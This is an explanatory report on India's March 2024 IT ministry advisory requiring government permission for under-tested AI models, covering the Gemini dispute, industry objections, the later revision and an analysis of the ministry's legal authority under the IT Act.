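# India's March 2024 advisory on government permission for under-tested AI models

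## What led to the advisory: India's platform law, deepfakes and the Gemini dispute

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms a letter about artificial intelligence, known as an advisory. Among other things, the ministry told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering users in India any AI model that was still under testing or unreliable. Founders, investors and lawyers objected, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with another that dropped the permission requirement and kept most of the rest. The episode caused so much argument in large part because an advisory is neither a statute nor a rule made under one.

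The ministry had spent the winter pressing platforms over deepfakes (AI-made video, images or audio that imitate real people). A week before the letter, a minister had publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law through an answer from its chatbot, Gemini. Without that background, the demand for permission looks like a sharp turn, because less than a year earlier the government had told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI.

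MeitY makes national policy on the internet. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) calls it the "nodal" ministry for technology regulation, meaning that it leads while other parts of government have their own views and some influence. Ashwini Vaishnaw was then the cabinet minister for IT and telecoms. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister of state, argued with Google in public.

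### How Indian law treats platforms

India's main law on online services is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). It is older than social media and does not specifically mention it, as Digital Planet notes in *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023). The Act treats social networks as "intermediaries", services that receive, store or transmit information on behalf of someone else. Intermediaries also include telecom companies, internet providers, online marketplaces and search engines, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*.

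In 2008 India's Parliament amended the Information Technology Act, 2000 to shield intermediaries from liability for what other people put on their services. This protection, in section 79, is known as safe harbour. If someone uploads a defamatory video to a sharing site, for example, the uploader is liable but the site is not, provided it meets certain conditions. The site must either do no more than provide access to a system that carries or stores other people's material, or play no part in starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or changing its contents. It must also observe "due diligence" and follow any further guidelines the government prescribes. The site loses the protection if it conspired in or aided the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material quickly after learning of it or being notified by the government.

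All of this concerns "third party information", but a chatbot composes its own sentences. In early 2024 it was an open question whether a chatbot could be an intermediary.

Section 79 does not spell out what due diligence involves. That is the job of the IT Rules, in full the Government of India's Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, which the government amended in October 2022 and again in April 2023. Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven kinds of content that intermediaries must try to keep off their services. Much of the list would be at home in any platform's terms of use:

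- material that the user has no right to post, and infringements of patents, trademarks or copyright;
- obscene, harassing or privacy-invading material, incitement to communal violence, and anything harmful to children;
- malicious software;
- online games without official verification, and advertisements for them;
- threats to India's unity, security, public order or foreign relations;
- anything that "violates any law for the time being in force".

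The remaining two kinds matter most for AI. One is impersonation. The other is information that misleads people about where a message comes from, or by which someone "knowingly and intentionally communicates any misinformation" or plainly false or misleading information. (Since April 2023 this last item has also covered claims about central government business that an official fact-check unit identifies as false.)

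Until October 2022 a platform only had to tell its users not to post anything on this list. The first amendment required "reasonable efforts" to cause users not to post it, and the second added the words "by itself", which apparently extends the rule to the platform's own conduct. Under other provisions, a platform has 36 hours to remove unlawful material after a court order or an official notice, and 24 hours to act on a victim's complaint about intimate images or an impersonation, including "artificially morphed images".

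A platform that fails in these duties risks losing its safe harbour. The loss is not itself a penalty, since anyone who wants to punish the platform must still show that the content broke some law, but without this defence the platform could face consequences more serious than a fine. Chandrasekhar often reminded companies of this risk. Udayavani's article *Govt issues advisory to social media companies on Rashmika Mandanna deep fake* reports that he pointed to Rule 7, under which people harmed by a platform's failure can take it to court under the Indian Penal Code.

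An advisory ranks below both the Act and the Rules. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that advisories are not binding under Indian law but do indicate the government's thinking. According to Tech Policy Press, an advisory can only clarify existing law, whereas a notification is a formal instrument with statutory force. Judging by the title of Digital India's *Government has issued multiple advisories emphasizing the observance of due diligence obligations*, the government describes advisories in a similar way. Unlike advisories, rules made under the IT Act must be laid before Parliament. CCG, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, later opposed a plan to make advisories binding partly because it would bypass that step.

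An advisory still carries some risk for a platform. It sets out how the ministry reads the Rules, and if the platform ignores that reading, the ministry can argue that the platform has failed in its due diligence and lost safe harbour. The argument may be wrong, but to prove that, the company has to risk a court case with its main defence in dispute.

### What the government had said about AI

Mohanty and Sahu describe a government that, from 2022 on, swung between leaving AI alone and intervening directly. The spring of 2023 is a good example. On 9 March, Chandrasekhar presented the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the IT Act, in Bengaluru. The slides, published as the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), include a line on the "definition and regulation of hi-risk AI systems" through a legal framework for testing their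 quality. Another slide lists AI as a type of intermediary, alongside search engines, e-commerce and gaming, above the question "Should there be 'Safe Harbour' at all for intermediaries?" The Hindu focused on that question and reported that the government was reconsidering the safe harbour principle.

In an annex to the slides, the ministry listed the shortcomings of the IT Act, including a lack of adequate regulation for assessing high-risk automated decision-making. Yet a year later, it relied on the same Act and its Rules when it wrote to companies about AI models.

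In April, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, in a written answer that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", the Deccan Herald reported. Companies remembered this statement, but in the same answer he also acknowledged bias, privacy violations and unclear responsibility for harm, and pointed to work on standards and best practice as the response. By May the government's message had moved back towards regulation, combined with support for startups, as OrissaPOST reported in *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation* (2023).

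These statements can be reconciled. A government can decline to regulate the growth of a technology and still want tests for its riskiest uses, and the Digital India Act was never meant to cover only AI. But nobody outside government could check whether they were consistent, because the ministry had not released a draft of the Act by the time of the March 2024 letter, as the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, observed. On 20 February 2024, Chandrasekhar promised a first draft of AI regulations by June or July, according to The Wire. A company that heard this would have expected months of notice, but the demand for permission came ten days later.

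### Deepfakes and the December 2023 advisory

In early November 2023 a manipulated video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread across Indian social media, and she publicly denounced it. Chandrasekhar called deepfakes an "even more dangerous and damaging form of misinformation" than earlier ones. On 7 November the government sent the large social media companies an advisory. The companies were to identify deepfakes and other rule-breaking content and remove it within 36 hours of a report, according to the Deccan Herald's *Rashmika Mandanna deepfake video*.

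Prime Minister Narendra Modi expressed concern about deepfakes the same month, and Vaishnaw announced that the government would write regulations on them. JURIST reported in *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) that no draft had appeared by late December. The ministry instead issued another advisory, this time to all intermediaries. The ministry dated it 26 December 2023, though some law-firm notes give the 23rd.

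Much of the December advisory was about what platforms should tell their users. According to Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023), which reprints the government's press release, platforms were to explain the content banned under Rule 3(1)(b) in clear language in their terms of service. They were to tell users about it at first registration and remind them at every login and whenever they uploaded or shared something. Platforms also had to inform users of the criminal penalties that might apply, and to state in their terms that platforms must report violations of the law to the police and other enforcement agencies.

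The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), an answer Chandrasekhar gave to the upper house of Parliament on 9 February 2024, lists other instructions. Platforms were to find and remove misinformation and impersonations, including deepfakes. They were also to offer simple reporting tools inside their apps, obey the government's appeal committees on user complaints, and keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. The list ends with a warning that platforms that did not comply would lose their protection under section 79.

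The ministry presented all this as compliance with existing rules, and most of it was. Argus Partners, in *Combating Misinformation And Deepfakes* (2024), convincingly traces the treatment of deepfakes to the items on misinformation and impersonation in Rule 3(1)(b). But the IT Rules only require a platform to inform users of its terms periodically, and at least once a year. By asking for a reminder at every login and every upload, even this fairly uncontroversial advisory went well beyond the text of the Rules.

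It drew far less protest than the March letter would, probably in part because the law fitted the problem. A deepfake on a social network is a file that a user uploads and a company hosts, and section 79 and Rule 3(1)(b) are meant to govern such content. In February the ministry applied the same rule to a chatbot.

### The Gemini dispute

A user of the social network X asked Gemini whether Modi was a fascist, asked similar questions about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and the former US president Donald Trump, and posted the answers side by side. Gemini replied that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised ...", citing the Hindu nationalist ideology of his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a crackdown on dissent and violence against religious minorities. It was evasive about the other two, calling the question about Zelenskyy complex and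 highly contested and suggesting a Google search for Trump, as Scroll.in reported in *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply*.

The contrast caused as much anger as the answer itself. A journalist associated with the news site Firstpost called Gemini "downright malicious" and urged the government to take note. Chandrasekhar replied on X within twelve hours, on Friday 23 February. The minister wrote that the answers were "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" and also broke "several provisions of the Criminal code".

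Chandrasekhar did not explain how. The Wire objected that the sentence about Modi was a statement of fact, since people had made the accusation, and that it was hard to see which part of the rule it broke. The objection is a good one, because the most obviously relevant item in Rule 3(1)(b) covers falsehoods communicated "knowingly and intentionally", and a report that critics have accused a politician of something is not false if they have. Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert, added that language models are not deterministic, so the same question can produce opposite answers at different times. If so, the screenshots were weak evidence that Google had decided to treat Modi differently. They do show uneven treatment on that occasion, which a user could fairly complain about, but uneven treatment of politicians is not one of the rule's eleven items.

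Google replied by e-mail on Saturday 24 February that it had "worked quickly to address this issue", but conceded that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics, according to Business Standard's *Gemini not reliable on political topics*. Chandrasekhar answered on X, in a post that The Tribune reported the same day, "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law". The minister added that India's "digital nagriks" (digital citizens) were not to be "experimented on" with unreliable platforms, algorithms or models. Within a week the ministry was using the word "unreliable" to describe the models that would need permission.

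According to The Wire, citing the newsletter The India Cable, the minister had earlier accused Google of bias and warned of police action after Gemini's predecessor, Bard, described the pro-Modi website OpIndia as biased and unreliable. Google did not respond at the time. After the February dispute, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in an internal memo that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and called this unacceptable. The Wire treats the memo as Google giving in to the Indian government, but the passage it quotes doesn't mention India, and Gemini was facing criticism in the West at the same time.

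### Krutrim and the coming election

Like Google, the start-up Krutrim had an embarrassing chatbot that week. Founded by Bhavish Aggarwal of the ride-hailing company Ola, Krutrim had recently raised $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, and it opened its chatbot to the public in late February. Users soon found that the chatbot named the West Indies as winners of the 1983 Cricket World Cup, which India won. NDTV (2024) reported that it also gave the date as 15 October 2021 and described Hillary Clinton defeating Trump in a 2014 presidential election. Analytics India Magazine found that it named OpenAI as its maker. The company admitted that its limited training data could lead to "occasional inaccuracies or biases".

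The Internet Governance Project noted that Krutrim's failures received far less attention than Gemini's. This is odd if the government was worried about unreliable output, because Krutrim's answers were "patently false" in a way that Gemini's sentence about Modi was not. Perhaps officials cared more about Gemini because of Google's reach, and a wrong cricket result does little harm. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that accuracy was their only concern.

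A general election was due to begin in April. According to IAPP, the government had stepped up its efforts against deepfakes and AI misinformation before the vote, and the Internet Governance Project linked growing scrutiny of foreign technology companies to the election period. The approaching election would have strengthened both a sincere fear of faked videos and a dislike of unflattering chatbots, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed to the advisory. Chandrasekhar also had a personal stake in the election, since by the first days of March he was a BJP candidate for the Lok Sabha.

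The idea for the March letter may not have come from MeitY. One official told Mohanty and Sahu that it resulted from another agency's influence. This is a single anonymous remark, made after heavy criticism of the letter had given anyone at the ministry reason to distance themselves from it. MeitY's cyber law group sent the letter on the evening of Friday 1 March, six days after Google's e-mail.

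## The advisory of 1 March 2024 and the reaction to it

Sandip Chatterjee, who coordinated the ministry's cyber law group, signed the two-page letter. The ministry did not publish it, but press reports soon made its wording public. TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches* relied on a copy that its staff had reviewed, and NDTV ran a news-agency report that quoted nearly every clause.

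The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) opens as a follow-up to the December deepfake advisory, and its title does not suggest a new policy on AI. The ministry complained that platforms were failing in their due diligence under the IT Rules, but it named no platform and gave no example. It then set out instructions for "all intermediaries / platforms".

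### Clause by clause

The first instruction was for platforms to "ensure" that AI tools on their systems did not let users post or share anything banned under Rule 3(1)(b), or otherwise break the IT Act. The Rule itself requires only "reasonable efforts". A company that blocked most illegal output would arguably meet the Rule's standard, but it would not meet the advisory's.

Platforms also had to make sure that their systems did not permit "any bias or discrimination" or "threaten the integrity of the electoral process". Rule 3(1)(b) has no item on bias, as Prateek Waghre, who headed the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out in Scroll's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*. The new clause filled that gap, at least on paper. CeRAI's *Beyond the AI advisory*, an essay from a research centre on responsible AI, argues that fairness is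 subjective and that compliance is "near impossible" without technical guidance, test datasets or safety benchmarks, none of which the ministry supplied.

The advisory also required companies to obtain "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users "on Indian Internet", and to label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability of the output generated". A "consent popup", in which users would acknowledge the risk of wrong answers, was optional. The permission clause covered "software(s) or algorithm(s)" as well as AI models, so read literally it might have applied to a test version of an ordinary photo app, though the ministry is unlikely to have meant that.

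Platforms were to tell users, in their terms of service and user agreements, that anyone who dealt in unlawful material could lose the content, their account or their access to the service, and could be punished under the law.

The longest clause, on synthetic content, applied to any intermediary whose software helped people create or alter text, sound or video that "may be used potentially as misinformation or deepfake". Almost any text could be used that way, so the clause covered writing assistants and image editors as well as face-swapping apps. The intermediary was to label such content or embed a "permanent unique metadata or identifier" in the file.

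It is unclear what that record had to reveal, because the sentence gives two alternatives joined by "or". The identifier should either show that someone made the content with the intermediary's tools or identify the user, the intermediary and the "creator or first originator" of the misinformation. A company could satisfy the first with a standard "made with AI" mark, but the second would require it to trace a picture back to a person. CeRAI, discussing a similar duty in the revised advisory, notes that technical experts doubt this is always feasible, especially once a file has left the platform. Plain text is even harder to trace, because copying a chatbot's answer and pasting it elsewhere leaves the file's metadata behind.

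The ministry ended the advisory by warning that platforms or their users could be prosecuted under the IT Act and other criminal laws for breaching the IT Act or the IT Rules. This warning concerned laws that already bound everyone, not the new instructions. But the two-page document also used the words "advised", "must", "requested" and "compliance with the above with immediate effect", so a company lawyer could understandably have taken the advice as part of the legal warning. All intermediaries were to send the ministry an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days, a deadline that a compliance note from Lexplosion gave as 16 March.

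### What the ministry left out

The ministry did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable". Sinha (2024) points out in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* that no Indian law defines such terms and that they have no accepted meaning in the scientific literature. The IT Act and the IT Rules do not define "platform" either. In *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India*, the law firm Khaitan & Co was still waiting to learn how much testing would be enough.

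There was also no procedure for obtaining permission: no application form, no office to send it to, no official assigned to decide, no time limit, no grounds for refusal and no route of appeal. The advisory required permission from "the Government of India" without naming a ministry. ProductGeeks' *India's BrainDrain 2.0 begins* asked who in government had the authority or the knowledge to approve a model.

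The ministry also did not address models that were already on the market. ChatGPT and Gemini had users in India on 1 March. If they counted as unreliable, "immediate effect" would have meant shutting them off at once and applying for permission to restore them. Developers also update their models often, and it was unclear whether each new version needed fresh permission.

The worst of these gaps was the meaning of "unreliable", because the word fits every language model. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each time among likely continuations, usually with some randomness. Developers can make errors rarer but can't rule them out. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology-policy publication Medianama, told Scroll, "You cannot rely on AI chatbots for accuracy or facts". The ministry apparently agreed, since it wanted labels about "inherent" fallibility. If these models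 are inherently fallible, they are all unreliable and all need permission.

A regulator could avoid this result by setting a threshold, such as a maximum error rate on a published set of questions. Ishan Sharma, founder of the startup Dubpro.AI, similarly suggested in Inc42's *Is India Ready To Foster The GenAI Revolution?* that the government could have established a benchmarking protocol before issuing an advisory.

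The clause can also be read more narrowly. *India Warns Devs — No Unreliable AI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took it to cover models that "their developers consider unreliable or still in testing". This fits Chandrasekhar's insistence at the time, reported by The Digital Insider, that AI platforms could not escape accountability "by saying that their platform is under testing", which was more or less what Google had tried to do over Gemini. On this reading, the ministry wanted to stop companies from using testing as an excuse. But a developer that honestly called its model experimental would then need permission, while a competitor with an equally unreliable model could call it finished and launch immediately.

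### The objections

Criticism began over the weekend, mostly on X. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote "What a travesty". CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public* also quotes him as writing "It's anti innovation. It's anti public." These were the most widely quoted reactions, but they contain very little argument, and people closer to Indian startups were more specific.

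Many of them worried about cost. Sinha quotes a complaint from startups that the advisory "only allows giant corporations who can afford additional resources for testing, and government approval". The Wire reported that Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the AI company Abacus.AI, wrote that "you now need approval for merely deploying a 7b open-source model". A "7b" model has about seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is small enough for a hobbyist to run on a good home computer. Applying to a ministry that had set no form or deadline could cost a five-person company more than the product. Pratik Desai, whose startup Kissan AI was training an inexpensive model to recognise crop pests and diseases, called the news "terrible and demotivating" after four years of full-time work on AI for Indian farmers.

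Delay is a separate problem that affects rich companies too. Software firms usually release an early version, watch how people use it and improve it. ProductGeeks objected that the permission requirement left "no room for iteration", because a company would have to finish the product before the government looked at it. It also predicted that a startup in Dubai or Stockholm would simply block Indian users. Sharma worried about delays to large companies' models, because Dubpro.AI built its service on them. If access to those models suffered, he said, "overall business can plummet".

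Others compared the advisory to the "licence raj", the system under which Indian firms, until the reforms of 1991, needed government licences to open or expand a factory. The Wire and the Internet Governance Project reported the comparison. Reddy predicted forms "in triplicate" and "a dozen hoops to jump through", and argued that such hurdles help monopolies. Rohit Agarwal, chief executive of the startup Portkey.AI, accepted the need for guardrails but not "licensing-style directives for both small and large companies". One X user called the advisory India's "AI Salt Tax", after the colonial tax that Gandhi marched against in 1930. The salt tax comparison is exaggerated for a two-page letter, but the licence raj comparison is sound, since a permission without published criteria gives an official the same discretion that made the old licences valuable and open to abuse.

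That discretion was more worrying because the products answer questions about politics. In The Quint's *Is the Govt's AI Advisory an Attempt To Manipulate Information*, the advocates Ravi Singh Chhikara and Vaishali Chauhan wrote that the advisory "gives a power button to the government against AI platforms". The government could approve models whose answers it liked and hold back the others. They added that officials might dictate the wording of the warning labels. During the Gemini dispute, the lawyer Apar Gupta had asked whether a minister should hold powers of internet censorship or whether they belonged with a transparent and independent body.

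There is no evidence that anyone in government planned to use the permission requirement this way, but the objection doesn't depend on such a plan. An election was weeks away, and a minister had just denounced a chatbot for an answer about the prime minister. Any company applying for permission would have known both facts, and could have made its model more cautious about Modi before applying, without being asked. This seems the most serious of the objections, because better drafting would not have removed it. The ministry could have cut costs with a simple form and delays with a 30-day limit, but companies would still have had a reason to censor what their models said about politicians if politicians had to approve those models.

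The organised industry was quieter than the founders. The April 2024 issue of *Public Policy Monthly Mailer* (2024), published by nasscom, India's main technology trade association, lists submissions to government on competition law and electronic records but has only a neutral summary of the revised AI advisory. Nasscom may have lobbied earlier or in private, but the public opposition came largely from individuals posting on X.

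### The ministers' answers

At first Chandrasekhar defended the permission requirement as it stood. He said India was moving to a regime in which "a lot of rigour is needed before a product is launched", and asked why AI should lack the guardrails that cars and microprocessors have between the laboratory and the public. TechCrunch quoted him as saying the advisory was "signalling that this is the future of regulation".

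The comparison with cars is reasonable up to a point, but a car maker knows in advance which safety standards a vehicle must meet and who will test it. Microprocessors help his case less, because their makers test them exhaustively but do not generally ask a government for permission to sell each new design. The examples therefore support a duty to test, and perhaps a published standard, more than a requirement to get a ministry's permission.

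The Digital Insider reported a suggestion that companies applying for permission might have to demonstrate their product to government officials or put it through a stress test. A later legal note on Mondaq connects the idea with Chandrasekhar's call for rigour. Neither source names the person who suggested it, and the advisory contains no such step.

On Monday 4 March the minister narrowed the requirement, writing on X that the advisory was "aimed at the Significant platforms" and that the need for permission "is only for large platforms and will not apply to startups", according to ThePrint's *Govt clarifies on advisory asking companies to seek nod for AI platforms*. He described permission, labels and user consent as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. In another post that day he complained of "noise and confusion" from people who should know better.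 He said platforms already had duties under IT and criminal law, so the best protection was to use labels and explicit consent and, for a major platform, to "take permission from govt before u deploy error prone platforms".

Over one weekend, what the advisory said platforms "must" do had become advice on how to avoid lawsuits. The Decoder's *India tightens regulation of AI models from major tech platforms* reports that Chandrasekhar attributed fears about small open-source models to a misunderstanding. But the people who had those fears had read the letter correctly, since it was addressed to all intermediaries and platforms and contained no exemption by size.

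Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, narrowed the advisory's scope further at a press conference. He said it would apply to social media and not to platforms working in healthcare or agriculture, The Wire (2024) reported, and that it was not a "regulatory framework" but advice to "test your model before launching". A company can test a model by itself. He also defended the advisory as necessary for the safety of citizens and of democracy, according to Deccan Herald's *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term* (2024).

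Desai welcomed the exemption as "a good start" and asked the government to define a startup by revenue and number of users. The request was sensible, because the ministers had not made clear whether Krutrim, a new company valued at $1 billion, was a startup or a large platform. They also gave no guidance to medium-sized software firms that were neither. Khaitan & Co observed that no formal clarification or amendment had followed the ministers' remarks, so companies using the exemption were relying on posts and press comments that contradicted an official letter.

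The term "significant platforms" resembles a category in the IT Rules, the "significant social media intermediary", which has more than 5 million users in India and mainly exists to let users interact with one another. Hindustan Times' *AI advisory is only for significant platforms, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar* applied this definition to ChatGPT, Gemini and Krutrim and found that it fits them badly, because their users interact with a machine. If the ministers meant this category, they may have exempted the chatbot that started the dispute.

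The idea that permission would serve as an "insurance policy" also drew questions. Mishi Choudhary, a lawyer, asked how the government could provide insurance in a lawsuit between private parties. Hindustan Times asked whether users could sue the government for approving a faulty model. Sinha asked why startups should go without permission if it protected companies. The ministry's letter offered no immunity, so a company with permission could have cited it in court but would have had no assurance that a judge would give it any weight.

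The exemption answered the complaint about cost for small firms that train or run their own models. Firms like Sharma's got less from it, because the models they depended on belonged to companies that still needed permission. It also made the political worry slightly worse, because the models with the most users, and so the most influence on voters, still needed approval. The Internet Governance Project argued that restrictions on large platforms would let the government "strategically exert control" over AI in India, and that a rule based on size could hinder competition without preventing harm.

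### Defenders, and signs of compliance

The advisory had some support outside government. On 7 March Gaurav Sahay of the law firm Fox Mandal called the permission requirement "a proactive approach to mitigate potential harms" and praised the labels and popups for helping users judge what they read. He added that success would depend on enforcement. CeRAI considered the March letter "timely", given how many AI tools companies were releasing before an election, but criticised its lack of clarity. Arjun Rao, a partner at the investment firm Speciale Invest, told Inc42 that the government wanted to remind everybody "to be responsible about building the technology".

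The advisory's defenders had a point about premature releases. Google and Krutrim had both released chatbots to the public and then conceded that the answers could be unreliable. Labels address part of that problem with little effort. Requiring permission would help further only if officials could tell a sound model from an unsound one, and none of the defenders explained how they would. CeRAI proposed that platforms report their internal test results for independent experts to evaluate, which would leave the judgement to people able to make it. DeepLearning.AI preferred rules for specific harmful applications rather than for general-purpose models.

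It is hard to establish how much damage the letter did. Tanuj Bhojwani, head of the AI group People+AI, told Inc42 that investor confidence had suffered and that some partnerships and deals were being delayed while Western partners waited for clarity. In the same article, Rao said the advisory had not affected investor sentiment "in any way". Neither gave figures or named a deal.

There is no public sign that any company applied for permission or filed a status report, or that the ministry granted or refused permission. The law firm BTG Advaya, in *India's IT Ministry Issues 'Advisory' On AI Products* (2024), suspected that the demand for reports "may be a non-starter", since the ministry had asked every intermediary in a huge market to report without explaining how it would handle the replies. The lack of public evidence proves little, because companies would have sent such papers privately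 to the ministry, which had not published the advisory itself. But companies also had good reason to wait, since the reports were not due until 16 March and the ministry dropped the demand for them on 15 March.

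## Whether the ministry had the power to require permission

A company that released an unreliable model without permission in early March 2024 would probably have broken no law. The IT Act gives the government no general power to approve software before release. Section 79 comes closest, but it works only through formal rules. Companies also have reasons other than legal obligation to follow a ministry's letters. In 2026, MeitY drafted a rule that would make its advisories binding.

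### What the ministry cited

When the Indian government makes rules, it normally states its authority first. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* (2011), an earlier set of rules for platforms, begin by invoking sections 79 and 87 of the IT Act. The government issued them as a numbered notification, to take effect on publication in the Official Gazette.

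The ministry's letter of 1 March 2024 referred to the IT Act and the IT Rules in general, and to Rule 3(1)(b) for the content that AI tools must not help to spread. It cited no provision for the permission requirement, as Sinha pointed out within days. Sinha guesses that the ministry was relying on Rule 3(1)(b), but that rule imposes a duty to try to prevent harm, which is different from a duty to ask an official for permission first.

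The letter is also missing from the list of notifications under the Act on India Code, a government database of legislation, which runs up to 6 March 2024. This is limited evidence, because the list also leaves out the 2022 and 2023 amendments to the IT Rules, which the government published in the Gazette.

Indian courts generally uphold an official act if the law gave officials the power to do it, even if they cited the wrong provision or none. The missing citation would therefore not have settled a court case, and the question is whether any part of the Act could have supported the requirement.

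### Section 79 and the word "prescribe"

The best candidate for the source of this power is section 79(2)(c), which sets conditions for safe harbour. According to Indian Kanoon's *Section 79(2) in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, an intermediary must observe due diligence "while discharging his duties under this Act" and follow "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe in this behalf".

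A ministry can't prescribe something by letter under the Information Technology Act, because the Act's definitions section, as reproduced by the Income Tax Department, defines "prescribed" as "prescribed by rules made under this Act".

Section 87 lets the government make rules to carry out the Act's provisions, including guidelines for intermediaries, but requires it to lay them before Parliament. *CCG NLUD's Written Submission* (Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a Supreme Court decision, *Kerala State Electricity Board v. Indian Aluminium Co.*, for the point that laying is more than a formality, because it is how Parliament oversees laws that the executive writes. A lawyers' newsletter on Mondaq (2026) applies the same requirement to guidelines under section 79(2)(c).

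The advisory was a letter from the head of a ministry group and took effect immediately, so it didn't meet that standard. Because the government had not "prescribed" it as a guideline, a company could not lose safe harbour under that half of the clause for ignoring it.

The other half, on due diligence, does not contain the word "prescribe", so the ministry could still argue that a careful company follows its regulator's advice. This argument has some force for the labels on AI output but is weak for permission, because the clause concerns an intermediary's duties under the Act, and the Act creates no duty to get software approved. Parliament wrote licensing into the Act where it wanted it, and the Act's definition of "licence" covers only those granted to Certifying Authorities, the bodies that issue digital signature certificates.

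Putting the permission requirement into a formal rule would have fixed the procedural defect, but a rule may not go further than the Act it carries out. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down the fact-check unit that the government had added to the IT Rules in 2023. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the court found that the amendment creating the unit exceeded the government's powers under section 87, and also noted that the government had not laid it before Parliament. The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear the government's appeal, but Mondaq reports that it declined to suspend the judgment in the meantime. A permission rule would have been at least as vulnerable, because the fact-check unit dealt with what users post, which is the subject of section 79, and approving a product before anyone uses it is further from that subject.

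Even a valid guideline under section 79 could not have banned a model. The section gives companies a defence against liability for their users' posts, provided they meet certain conditions. A company that ignored the guideline would have risked losing that defence, but it could have gone on offering the model.

### Blocking under section 69A

Section 69A lets the central government order companies to block public access to online information on a short list of grounds: India's sovereignty and integrity, defence, security, foreign relations, public order, and the prevention of incitement to certain related crimes. Officials must record their reasons in writing. Under rules from 2009, a designated officer receives blocking requests, a committee examines them, and the people affected normally get a chance to respond, except in emergencies. In 2020 the government used section 69A to block TikTok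 and dozens of other Chinese apps, so it could probably block a chatbot too, if it could connect the chatbot to one of the grounds.

Section 69A requires the government to give a lawful reason before it blocks a product. The March letter would have kept a product unavailable until the government approved it, and officials would not have had to give reasons for refusing. Unreliability is also not a ground for blocking under section 69A, so the government could not have blocked Krutrim for its mistake about the 1983 Cricket World Cup, which did not threaten public order.

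The power to issue takedown notices under section 79(3)(b) does not support the requirement either. Sarkar and colleagues argue that such a notice must identify the material and go directly to the intermediary concerned. The advisory met neither condition because it was a letter telling all platforms to seek approval for a whole class of software.

MeitY has continued to treat advisories as separate from blocking orders. In December 2026 it advised platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users, but this advice does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

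### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

The ministry's main threat was the loss of safe harbour, which matters only to a company that has it. Section 79 gives safe harbour only for "third party information", which the Act, in the text on itlaw.in, defines as "any information dealt with by an intermediary in his capacity as an intermediary". This definition is nearly circular, because a judge must decide in what capacity the company was acting before applying it.

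The conditions in section 79(2)(b) are more helpful. When a user asked Gemini about Modi, the user started the exchange and received the answer, so Google could plausibly claim that it had not started the transmission or chosen the recipient. It would have struggled to claim that it had not selected or modified the information, because its model composed the answer. Google might reply that the model only recombines other people's writing, but that is a strained description of sentences that may appear on no other website.

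Many services both pass on other people's material and publish their own. When a search engine displays links under an AI-written summary, the links are other people's material and the summary is probably the search engine's own. Mohanty and Sahu report that generative AI may not fit neatly as either an "intermediary" or a "publisher", and one lawyer told them that the Act's categories are "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI.

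More than two years after the March letter, the government still had not settled which AI systems count as intermediaries. In July 2026 it was asked in the Lok Sabha whether chatbots do, and whether it would issue guidelines to separate AI systems that lead users to other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied in writing that the answer "depends upon the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). This is a fair statement of the law, but it didn't tell OpenAI or Google whether their chatbots were intermediaries. Two months later the government questioned whether Meta was an intermediary for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026).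 This too suggests that officials look at particular functions and not only at the company as a whole.

If a chatbot is not an intermediary, its maker has no safe harbour for the chatbot's answers that the ministry could remove. The duties that the IT Rules place on intermediaries don't apply to those answers either. The ministry also addressed the advisory to "platforms", an undefined category, but this did not close the gap. Under ordinary law, someone whom the chatbot defames can still sue the company, and prosecutors can bring charges if they can prove every element of an offence, including any required intent.

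If a chatbot is an intermediary, its maker can lose safe harbour only by failing in its due diligence, which does not include getting permission. So the ministry lacked the power to require permission whether or not a chatbot is an intermediary. Its threat was also weakest against the companies whose chatbots had prompted the advisory, because they were the least likely to have safe harbour for what their models wrote. Vaishnaw later said the advisory was meant for social media, which fits the Act better than the advisory's own wording does.

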